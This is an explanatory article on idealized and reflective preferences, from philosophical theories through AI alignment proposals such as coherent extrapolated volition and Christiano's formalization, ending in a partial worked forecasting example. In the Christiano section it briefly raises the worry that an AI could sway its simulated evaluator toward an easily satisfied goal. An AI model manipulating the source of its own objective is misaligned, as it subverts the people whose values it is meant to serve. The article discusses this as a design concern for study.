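# Idealized and reflective preferences: predicting what people would want, and choosing the conditions

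## Present preferences and preferences after reflection

An idealized preference is what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better or had more experience. The term applies when someone treats that hypothetical preference as an authority on how to act for the person. Philosophers use the idea in theories of what makes a life go well for the person living it. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions, consider it one candidate for what such systems should aim at.

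In ordinary life, learning a fact can change what a person wants. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison, and someone who no longer wants to see a man hanged after learning that he is the defence attorney and not the accused. In both cases the later preference seems better than the earlier one. A bystander who knows about the poison withholds the glass, even if the drinker asks for it, because the drinker would not want it if they knew. The bystander can predict this because only one missing fact matters, but most choices are more complicated.

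### Wants that cause choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Scholars still disagree about what sort of thing such an evaluation is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, and some economists still hold that a preference only captures a pattern in what somebody picks. Mentalists hold that preferences are real states of mind. They point out that people have preferences about things they don't get to choose, such as which lottery prize they win. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism and compare preferences to electrons, which are real although nobody observes them directly. The book chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* adds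 that preferences combine with beliefs to cause choices.

A *behavioural preference* is a present want or ranking that helps cause a person's choices, so an observer can use those choices as evidence of what the person wants. However, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that many different goals fit any given behaviour, so the observer also has to make assumptions about how rational the person is. Someone who drives past the gym every evening may not care about fitness, or may care a lot but be tired.

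### Ana's two homes

Ana, a hypothetical person, is choosing between a large house with a long commute and a small flat near her work. Today she picks the house. From this choice and the listings she has lingered over, an observer might infer that she ranks space above time. That ranking, if she has it, is a behavioural preference. It existed when she chose and helped produce the choice.

Suppose that somebody wanted to ask Ana again under better conditions. There are at least three ways to go about it:

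- Procedure A: Ana reads a fact sheet about the two homes, with travel times, running costs and floor plans.
- Procedure B: Ana lives for a month in each home.
- Procedure C: Ana discusses the choice for a week with her family and with a critic who argues against whatever she is leaning towards.

Each of these is an *idealization procedure*, a stated way of improving a person's information, reasoning or circumstances before asking what they want. Ana's *counterfactual verdict* is what she would say or choose at the end of such a procedure. She has one verdict for each procedure, and they may differ. She might be unmoved by the fact sheet, hate the drive by the tenth morning, and want a spare room for her mother after a week with her family.

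A counterfactual verdict lies at the other end of the causal order from a behavioural preference:

present wants and beliefs → today's choice

procedure → altered wants and beliefs → verdict

Nobody has run procedures A, B or C, so their verdicts don't exist yet and cannot have caused Ana to pick the house. Ana may guess what she would think after a month of driving and let that guess sway her today, but then she is acting on a present belief about the verdict, which may be wrong. If she later spends the month driving and reaches a verdict, it can affect what she does next, but it doesn't explain the choices she made before it.

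Procedure B also shows that an idealization procedure may change what a person values as well as inform her. A month in a small flat would teach Ana what the flat is like, but it might also turn her into somebody who likes small flats. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) opens with much starker choices, such as between a secular and a religious life, in which people come to value some of what they find on whichever path they take.

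### Why anyone would correct a present want

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists eight short cases in which a person's present attitudes seem open to correction. Three of them show how much the corrections can differ.

Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. But Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness, made by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness, though he would care about real puppies as much as before. This change in his preferences is easy to describe because it comes from correcting a false belief.

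Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation instead would save several lives in expectation. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives means, or saw it happen, he would want to donate. Denny lacks a vivid picture of those lives, but he isn't missing a fact in the way that Alfred is. It takes some argument to show that such a picture should count for more than an equally vivid picture of evenings at the piano.

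Harriet has a sadistic desire to see a co-worker fail and suffer, and she wishes that she did not have it. Her desire need not rest on a false belief, and it may be fully vivid. Her wish to be rid of it is a *second-order preference*, a preference about one's own preferences or about how they should form. If we say that the idealized Harriet lacks the sadistic desire, we favor her second-order preference over that desire. Most readers will gladly do so, but the facts about her psychology show only that the two conflict.

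Carlsmith remarks that basically only one of the eight cases, Alfred's, is a straightforward mistake about how to get what one already wants. But much of the appeal of idealized preferences comes from cases like Alfred's and Loeb's glass of poison, where hardly anyone would object to the correction.

Some philosophers go further and hold that idealized attitudes are the source of value. *Idealizing subjectivism*, in Carlsmith's definition, holds that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, the person would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. These attitudes might be desires, judgments, commitments or cares. "Relative to a person" means roughly that the value gives reasons to that person, and perhaps to nobody else.

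The word "because" in the definition separates idealizing subjectivism from belief in objective values. Someone who believes in objective values could also say that a perfectly informed person would value the right things, but they would mean that reflection detects value that was already there. According to idealizing subjectivism, the attitude a person has at the end of the procedure makes the thing valuable for them. This view is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about what is valuable for them, as Alfred seems to be, without requiring values that exist independently of their attitudes. Its drawback is that it leaves no separate standard of value against which to test a procedure.

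One can use idealized preferences without holding this view. Someone who believes in objective value might treat Ana's verdict after two months of trial living as good evidence of what suits her, and an adviser with no theory of value might follow it out of respect for her.

### The same move in AI alignment

Much alignment work begins with behavioural preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) uses Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' term "preferentist" for the approach that turns people's preferences into data points and aims AI systems at them. It says this approach assumes, among other things, that preferences adequately represent human values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through behaviour are not a sufficient target. People click on links that neither benefit them nor reflect what they value,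 so a system that learns from those clicks learns the wrong thing.

One remedy is to aim at informed preferences, which *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* describes as what a person would want the system to do if they were rational and informed. This requires somebody to apply a corrective filter to the preferences that people actually show, which makes the approach, as the paper observes, "no longer strictly empiricist". The filter also does not guarantee decent results, since a well-informed person can still want to harm others.

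Proposals of this kind keep appearing. The best known is probably coherent extrapolated volition, which appeals in part to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. *Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, argues for aligning AI to what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, instead of to aggregated preferences. For instance, they may want an AI that is accurate rather than flattering.

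*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, already uses a modest version of idealized preferences. Under its guidelines, a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". The document gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. People asking for code rarely stop to reflect on this, so Claude has to estimate what they would conclude if they did. That conclusion is an idealized preference because the guidelines give it the authority to decide which kinds of reliance are acceptable.

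### The vocabulary of prediction

Estimating a verdict requires some representation of how the person and the world work. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes a loose definition of a *world model* as "some piece of software's model of the world". Ana's case requires a world model in a narrower sense, one that assigns probabilities to facts, their causes and the results of interventions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to train roughly this kind of system, whose variables are true-or-false statements in ordinary language.

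Some of those statements concern things that nobody has observed. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model infers from what it helps to explain. "Ana dislikes driving" could be one. If Ana tells an estate agent that she does not mind the drive, the observation is that she said so, and she may still mind. Bengio and colleagues make this distinction by recording most sources in the form "someone claimed x", which leaves open whether x is true.

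The model starts with a probability for each such hypothesis, called the *prior*, and revises it using the data. The revised probability is called the *posterior*. Evidence that Ana once turned down two good jobs because of the travel should raise the model's probability that she dislikes driving, regardless of what she told the agent.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value, rather than just observing that it has that value. Pearl (2022) distinguishes the question "What if I see...?" from the question "What if I do...?". In the standard notation, which comes from his work on causal inference, P(y | x) is the probability of y on observing x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y on bringing x about.

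Let R stand for the procedure and V for the verdict. Suppose the records show that most buyers who tried out both homes for a month each, as in procedure B, went on to choose the flat. The trial may have changed their minds, or they may have arranged it because they already dreaded the commute. P(V = flat | R = B) doesn't separate these explanations. P(V = flat | do(R = B)) is the probability that a buyer would choose the flat if someone put them through the trial, whatever their leanings beforehand. Ana hasn't asked for a trial, so she needs the second probability, preferably estimated using what is known about her in particular. Asking what she would have chosen after a month in each home, given what she actually chose, is what Pearl classes as a counterfactual question, like asking whether Kennedy would be alive had Oswald not shot him.

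### What a forecast leaves open

"Ana would pick the flat after living in both homes" is a *descriptive claim*, which is about what is or would be the case. It can be true even if nobody ever finds out. "Ana's family should help her to get the flat" is a *normative claim*, which is about what people should do or value. A counterfactual verdict is purely descriptive. It becomes an idealized preference when somebody gives it authority over what to do for Ana, which is a normative step.

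Discussions of idealized preferences often treat three claims as one. One of them is that an idealized preference does not cause present behaviour. This is correct if nobody has run the idealizing procedure, and it means that an observer cannot read the preference directly from a person's choices, as they could a behavioural preference.

An idealized preference may be predictable even if it has no effect on present behaviour. Engineers forecast how a bridge would behave under a load it has never carried. If Ana hates getting up early, that trait affects her now and would affect her during a month of commuting, so evidence about the trait is also evidence about what she would conclude after that month. Predicting such a preference may still be difficult in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a demanding standard, on which a person deliberates thoroughly with all the pertinent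 information, calmly and without errors of reasoning. It comments that there seems to be no easy way to determine what the person would then prefer.

Predicting what someone would prefer after each procedure does not settle which procedure should count. Suppose a perfect world model predicts that Ana would choose the house after reading the fact sheet and the flat after two months of trial living. These predictions can both be true of Ana on the same day. If her family has to act on one of them, greater accuracy will not help them choose, because the model is already right about both. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about preferences that people already have: these come in layers, some immediate and some long-term, and it is unclear which layer should have authority.

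Some further fact might disqualify a procedure, such as a false figure on the fact sheet. Ana might also have firm views about how she wants to make up her mind. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that the usual requirements of full information and time to ponder are themselves higher-order preferences of this kind. Suppose a world model could forecast every one of Ana's verdicts. Could the facts or her own preferences then settle which verdict should guide those who act for her, or would somebody have to make a value judgment?

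## How idealization procedures are specified in philosophy and in alignment proposals

To predict Ana's verdict, a forecaster would need more detail than the instruction that she live for a month in each home. The instruction doesn't specify whether the trial starts with Ana as she is this week, tired from house-hunting, or after a holiday, or whether her mother comes to stay. It also doesn't specify whether someone asks for her verdict on the last evening in the flat or a year later, or whether they ask which home she wants or which she would recommend to the Ana who has tried neither.

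An idealization procedure has five settings:

1. The start: whose mind goes in, and in what state.
2. The changes: what information, abilities or experiences the person gains, and what errors or moods they lose.
3. The process: what the person then does, such as imagining, arguing or living with others.
4. The stopping point.
5. The read-out: what someone asks the changed person, and how the answer becomes a verdict.

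An idealization procedure can be written as V = O(P_T(C(S))). It starts with a person S, makes changes C, runs a process P until a stopping point T, and applies a read-out O to produce the verdict V. A proposal must fix all five settings to describe a single procedure, with one verdict or one spread of possible verdicts. Otherwise it describes a family of procedures whose verdicts may differ.

### Firth's observer and Brandt's therapy

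Philosophers developed these ideas to answer different questions. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth tried to explain what moral statements mean, and proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all of them vividly at once, has no interests or emotions directed at particular people or things, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth limits the observer's knowledge to non-ethical facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were right.

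Firth stipulates an observer who has all these traits instead of improving an actual person, so there is no process to run. The observer knows that Ana loves space, but that love isn't one of the observer's own motives. The phrase "otherwise normal" matters a lot, because two observers who know the same facts could react differently if one were more easily moved to pity.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asks which of a real person's current desires would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, his name for repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind at the right moments. These facts are limited to those available through the science, public evidence and logic of the person's own day. Brandt rules out using prestige, rewards, punishments or value-laden language to push the person one way.

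Brandt expects the therapy to work by undoing conditioning. Suppose someone was bitten by a dog in childhood and has avoided all dogs since. If they often picture, when a dog is near, how rarely dogs bite, the aversion may fade, and Brandt would then call it irrational. A desire that survives all this exposure counts as rational, even if it began just as arbitrarily and is simply hard to extinguish. An observer can read the result without asking the person anything, by seeing which desires remain and which new ones have appeared. Brandt is vague about how many repetitions are enough.

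### The conditional fallacy and Railton's adviser

Suppose Ana doesn't know how much she would like the neighbourhood around the flat, so renting a room nearby for two weeks would help her. If she had full information, she would not want the room, because she would already know everything it could teach her. If what is good for Ana is whatever she would want for herself with full information, then the two weeks have no value, even though they would help her precisely because she lacks that information.

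This is an example of what Robert Shope called the *conditional fallacy*, in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Someone commits it by explaining a present fact in terms of what would happen if some condition held, while overlooking that the condition would change the fact itself. Idealization is prone to this because it removes ignorance, confusion and weakness, and many sensible desires are for help with those things. For example, someone who wants a map or a second opinion would no longer want it if they were fully informed.

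Peter Railton avoids the problem by changing which of the idealized person's wants counts. In *Moral Realism* (1986) he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and surroundings and makes no mistakes about means and ends. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's actual condition, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

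The read-out is therefore what the informed self wants the actual self to do in the actual self's situation. Informed Ana has no use for the rented room, but she can still want uninformed Ana to take it. Michael Smith's *Internal Reasons* (1995) draws the same distinction, between treating one's ideal self as an example to copy and treating it as an adviser. It borrows a case from Gary Watson, in which a man who has just lost at squash feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent's face. A fully rational version of him would feel no such urge and would walk over to shake hands. If the real man also walked over, he might hit his opponent. As an adviser, the rational version would tell him to keep away.

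The advisory read-out adds the assumption that the informed self cares about the actual one. Lonnie-Plus might be indifferent to Lonnie, and Railton tries to guard against this by having Lonnie-Plus consider being in Lonnie's place. Railton doesn't describe how Lonnie-Plus takes in all that knowledge, and some critics, including Rosati, doubt that one mind could do it.

### What Lewis and Smith ask for

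David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A person with a drug habit may imagine the next dose perfectly and want it badly, but if they do not want to want it, they do not value it in Lewis's sense.

Under Lewis's procedure, Ana would imagine life in the flat as thoroughly as she can, including the noise through the wall. The result would be whether she then wants to want that life. She wouldn't need to know the running costs unless they affect what living there is like. The procedure is hard to apply to a choice between two things, because imagining one thoroughly may interfere with imagining the other.

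In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that a person has a reason to do something in their actual circumstances if, were they fully rational, they would want themselves to do it in those circumstances. He builds on Bernard Williams's conditions that the person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Smith adds that deliberating correctly includes trying to make one's desires fit together as a set, dropping some and acquiring others that explain or justify the rest.

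That gives Smith a process, which Railton lacks, and the process naturally ends when the desires are as coherent and unified as they can be. But someone who wants both to have space and to spend time with her family could make her desires more unified by dropping either one. Smith expects fully rational people to end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, and his account of reasons depends on that expectation.

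### Coherent extrapolated volition

Writers on AI took up theories of this kind early on. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommended them as a starting point for machine ethics. The best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), is older. It proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were ...". The proposal is about everybody at once, but much of it can be explained with one person, whom Yudkowsky calls Fred.

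In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A friend can easily work this out, because a Fred who knew where the diamond was would differ very little from the real one. In a harder version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone asks what he thinks the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. The different people he could become would write different programs, and the present Fred might not recognize any of them as himself.

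Three of the changes concern Fred's own mind. First, he gains knowledge, as with the boxes. Second, he thinks faster or better. Today's Fred would fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week of thought he would find a simpler way and prefer it. Third, he becomes more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people, when in fact he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, choosing this change on the basis of Fred's own wish about his character.

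With "grown up farther together," Yudkowsky specifies how people develop in the extrapolation. Real people develop by dealing with one another, so the extrapolation has to include other people and the ideas they pass on, rather than predict what Fred would become alone in a padded cell. It may leave out influences that it classifies as not worth following, such as the most appealing trash television.

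He also proposes three measures of how far to trust the result:

- *Spread* is high when the outcome is hard to predict or random. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, whether because of quantum events, unknown facts or a calculation that is too hard to do.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If Fred gets the banana he won't want it, and if he doesn't get it he will complain that he wanted it.
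- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

Spread combines two kinds of uncertainty that a forecaster would want to separate. Ana's verdict might be uncertain because nobody knows enough about her, in which case more evidence could reduce the spread. Or it might depend on whether it rains during her first week of commuting, which studying Ana would not help predict.

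If spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. He also treats warnings differently from positive instructions. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. This resembles Railton's adviser, except that in Yudkowsky's version the adviser's word counts for less the more he has changed from the person he advises.

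Yudkowsky calls the measures ad hoc. Later in the same paper he reconsiders his rules for how much influence the results should have, and concludes that they may not belong in the starting design. He also wants human helpers to be far more cautious than an AI. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks a friend should not press him further, because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere in one another's lives.

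Yudkowsky leaves the extrapolation process mostly undefined. In his description, the AI takes what it knows about a person named Fred, does "something complicated", and produces a volition. He warns that calling a process extrapolation guarantees nothing about it, since someone could replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret the movements of its leaves, and use the same word. He also doesn't say when the process should stop. To fill these gaps, he proposes that the first version work out what version people would want in its place, so that the programmers don't have to get everything right. They still have to choose the first version, and he accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones.

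*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea on Arbital, an online reference site about AI alignment, groups the changes under knowledge, consideration of arguments, and self-knowledge with some added self-control. For example, someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who wants to ban green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might change their mind after seeing how much bitterness lay behind the wish. The article notes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. A companion article, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, allows more time for arguments only if they are not "hacking my brain". Whoever applies that condition has to decide, for instance, whether a tearful plea from Ana's mother is an argument or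 a hack.

### Christiano's formalization of indirect normativity

Nick Bostrom's term *indirect normativity* covers proposals that give an AI a way to find out what to value, instead of a list of values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts one version into a formula. Let U(w) be the score that a person would give the world w "after an idealized process of reflection". The AI should then choose the action a that maximizes the expected value of U(w) given do(a). The formula is short because it uses the word "idealized" instead of specifying most of the conditions for reflection.

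The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to write out the missing part precisely enough for a mathematician. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, didn't consider the result an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The proposal runs roughly as follows:

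1. Collect detailed data about one person's brain, and define H as the mathematical model that accounts for the data. The definition can call for a search too large for any real computer, because nobody has to carry it out.
2. Define an imaginary environment in which H has a computer of unlimited power.
3. Let H reflect there on what is good. H can use the computer to create comfortable surroundings, and colleagues to work with.
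4. Take the output as a number, U.
5. Give an actual AI the goal of making U as large as possible.

The AI only has to reason about what the simulation would produce, not run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, which describes the reflection as lasting centuries, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is easy to define and very hard to calculate exactly, but a mathematician can still say something about its size.

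The online discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation* explains how a single number, U, could guide what an AI does. H may also use the computer to simulate the AI, and can then make U depend on how the AI behaves. The AI raises U by acting as H would wish. One participant worried that the AI's choices could instead sway H towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. A reply proposed that H should take no input from the AI, at least until H understands enough to study it safely.

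*Formalizing value extrapolation* also discusses the objection that a precise definition may be useless to an AI. Suppose the designers supply only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. H is still well defined, since a big enough search would find the data. But an AI that couldn't break the hash couldn't tell from the formal definition whether U is lower in worlds with torture. The designers might know that it is, because they know whose brain they scanned. The AI would therefore also need ordinary evidence about people, which the proposal's supporters suggest it could get by watching people or asking them.

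The conditional fallacy also arises here. A sceptic imagines kidnapping somebody and shutting them in a box to spend the rest of their life on one obvious moral question. The prisoner might grow resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. A defender of the proposal replies that H has unlimited computing power and can make life pleasant, but concedes that H would soon notice being in a hypothetical situation, and that the procedure could itself therefore change H's views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Others in the discussion thought that H's first choices about the surroundings could affect everything after them, or that H would be tempted to put off the task for ever.

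*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano has formalized how to safely outsource the problem to simulated people, but has not said how anyone's values should be extrapolated. He specifies exactly how the process starts and how its result is read out, but leaves the steps in between to H, the simulated person. This is defensible if H is wise and careful and has good reason to trust the later versions of himself. The discussion does not show how to check whether H meets these conditions.

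Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* uses much shorter periods of reflection. Let J be a procedure that answers questions. Christiano gets a couple of days to answer a question Q, may consult J as often as he likes, and gives the answer R[Q, J]. R[J] is the procedure that answers every question this way, and it should be at least as good as J because he had J's help. If J = R[J], more reflection of this kind changes nothing, and he describes J as his considered judgment. Such a J exists if J may answer at random, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, under which certain continuous functions must map at least one point to itself.

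The theorem does not guarantee that only one J satisfies the equation. Suppose Christiano would trust whatever J told him about a hard yes-or-no question. He would then agree with J whether it answered yes or no, so either version of J would pass the test. The equation replaces a stopping time with a condition for being finished, but the procedure would still need another way to choose among the answers that meet that condition.

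### Leake's interval and Russell's films

Tamsin Leake's 2022 proposal, the *question-answer counterfactual interval*, uses a stretch of real history instead of a separate model of a brain. For example, on Monday a computer might generate a random file so long that no other file in the world matches it. A researcher receives it as the "question", works for a few days and saves an "answer" file on Friday. An AI could then treat the week as a function from questions to answers. The verdict on a new question, such as a request to define a good goal for an AI, is what Friday's file would have contained if Monday's file had contained that question instead.

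The researcher in the altered week can also write a new question and some notes, which go into Monday's file in another copy of the week. A long deliberation could then consist of many short ones, each starting with a rested person. Leake takes most of the setting from the real world, including the person, the room and the interval. This leaves the difficult part to the AI's world model, which has to find those files among all the physical facts and define what it means to replace one while keeping everything else the same. The researcher decides how to use each week and how many weeks there are.

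In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines are uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. By preferences, Russell means preferences over entire futures. He asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing a whole life they might lead, in enough detail to be like living it. They could then say which life they prefer, or that they don't mind.

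The films add much information but remove nothing, so Harriet, who wishes she did not enjoy her co-worker's failures, might still prefer the film in which the co-worker fails. Russell also recognizes that people can be unsure of their own preferences. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit some people love and others can't bear, may not know whether they would like it. Since nobody can watch the films, the machine has to infer the verdict from choices made by people who haven't seen them. The preference Russell defines is therefore close to a counterfactual verdict, though the evidence for it is ordinary behaviour.

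### Reflective endorsement in AI developers' documents

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude applies idealization on a much smaller scale, to the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse. It treats reliance differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest.

The constitution doesn't say how long the imagined reflection lasts, what the person learns during it or whom they talk to. This hardly matters for someone who wants a short program to rename some files, because almost any sensible reflection would lead them to approve. In Yudkowsky's terms, the distance is short. It matters more for someone who talks to Claude every night because they are lonely. They might endorse the habit after reflecting alone for an evening but regret it after a weekend with old friends.

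*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) relies on actual permission instead. The paper has co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not company policy. It argues that AI should actively help people to flourish. Laukkonen and colleagues worry that this could turn into paternalism, so they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users permit a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. Under the constitution, Claude may have to estimate what a person would endorse, whereas Laukkonen and colleagues want the person to have agreed. Requiring agreement removes some of the guesswork, but it can't help a user who has never thought about the matter.

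### The settings compared

The table marks as "open" any setting that the account leaves to others or describes too loosely for someone to carry out.

| Account | Start | Changes | Process | Stopping point | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | An otherwise normal human mind, nobody in particular | All non-ethical facts, vividly pictured; no partial interests or emotions | None | None needed | The observer's reaction to an act |
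| Brandt | The actual person | Facts available in their day | Repeated, vivid attention without persuasion | Open | Which desires survive or appear |
| Railton | The actual person | Full, vivid knowledge; no errors of reasoning | Open | Open | What the informed self would want the actual self to want |
| Lewis | Any of "us" | Acquaintance with the thing itself | Imagining it | The fullest acquaintance possible | What the person desires to desire |
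| Smith | The actual person | Relevant truths; no false beliefs | Making desires fit together | Greatest coherence, with the measure open | What the rational self would want done in the actual situation |
| Yudkowsky | The person's present mind | Knowledge, better thinking, wished-for traits | Growing up with others; details open | Open | Wishes, weighted by spread, muddle and distance |
| Christiano, 2012 | A model of one brain | Unlimited computing power | Open: H decides | A very long time; exact point open | A number |
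| Leake | A real person at a real moment | A new question | Open: the person decides | End of the interval; number of intervals open | The answer file |
| Russell | The present person | Sight of two whole futures | Comparing them | End of the films | A preference, or indifference |
| Anthropic's constitution | The person talking to Claude | Open | "Reflection", otherwise open | Open | Approval of a kind of reliance |

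The gaps are mostly in the process and stopping-point columns. Railton can leave them open because he asks what a fully informed person would want, however they came to be informed. But a forecaster can't ignore how Ana becomes informed if the order in which she learns things affects what she ends up wanting. Leake and Christiano leave room in the same columns because they expect the people inside the procedure to fill in the details better than its designers could.

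Even a filled cell may contain a word that needs a standard, such as "relevant", "error", "normal" or "coherent". David Enoch has asked what could justify choosing such standards if no values exist independently of people's attitudes. Arbital acknowledges that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. It suggests building an AI that first learns what people mean by such terms, and only then giving it the task of extrapolating.

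The read-out can also require a choice of method. Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once and see which the person takes, measure which they would enjoy most, or leave the choice to them and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. The helper could also predict what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If that prediction varies widely with how someone explains the circularity to them, Arbital advises returning to one of the simpler methods.

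Designers could test a full specification against cases where they already trust the answer. Arbital says there would be reason to suspect an algorithm if it reported that there was no coherent sense in which people who knew more would still want to avoid destruction by a paperclip-making AI. But it warns against revising and retesting the algorithm a dozen times, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

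## Predicting a counterfactual preference with a probabilistic world model

Suppose Ana's family writes exact instructions for procedure B. Starting next Monday, Ana lives in the house for a month and then in the flat for a month, and on the last evening she writes the name of one home on a card. Her family wants to predict what she would write without making her move twice. They can use some conclusions drawn from her past choices, but the prediction needs a different calculation.

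### Two inferences side by side

An observer who infers a behavioural preference works backwards from what Ana did. Let a stand for her choices and θ for the ranking behind them. The observer first needs p(a | θ), the probability that somebody with the ranking θ would make the choices a. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each ranking:

p(θ | a) ∝ p(a | θ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the prior, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each candidate ranking, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

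Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that infer preferences from behaviour, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both often use the same formula, known as softmax, for p(a | θ). For a choice between two homes it is:

p(house | θ) = exp(u_house / σ) / [exp(u_house / σ) + exp(u_flat / σ)]

Here u_house and u_flat are the values Ana places on the homes, given what she believes today, and σ measures how loosely her choices follow those values. If σ is close to zero, she almost always picks the home she values more. If σ is very large, she picks each home about half the time. With σ = 1 and the house ahead by 1.4 units, she picks the house with probability about 0.80. In the economists' version, Ana always takes what she likes best, and her choices look random only because she notices things the observer doesn't, such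 as a smell in the hallway. The machine-learning version treats the randomness as part of how she chooses.

This method can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these inferred trade-offs improved route quality by 16–24%.

Someone who forecasts a counterfactual verdict works forwards, from a procedure to its result:

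p(V | do(R = r), data) = Σ_m p(V | do(R = r), m) × p(m | data)

V is the verdict, and do(R = r) again means that somebody puts Ana through procedure r, here B. "Data" covers everything the forecaster knows about Ana and other people. Each m is a candidate model of Ana, including her values, her beliefs and how two months of trial living would change both. The forecaster works out how likely each verdict is under each model, weights that probability by the model's posterior probability p(m | data), and sums over the models. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that would approximate this kind of average using causal models of the whole world.

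| | Behavioural preference | Counterfactual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | The ranking θ behind Ana's choices | What Ana would write after procedure r |
| Direction of inference | From an effect back to its cause | From a cause to an effect that has not happened |
| Main assumption | How rankings turn into choices | How the procedure changes Ana's beliefs and values |
| Direct check | None, because nobody observes θ | Run the procedure and read the card |

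### Ana's forecast

Ana's family considers two hypotheses. Under hypothesis 1, she knows what commuting is like. Under hypothesis 2, she underestimates how unpleasant it is. Given what she believes today, the house is ahead by 1.4 units in either case, so her actual choice has probability 0.80 under both hypotheses. The family therefore can't use her choice to work out which hypothesis is right.

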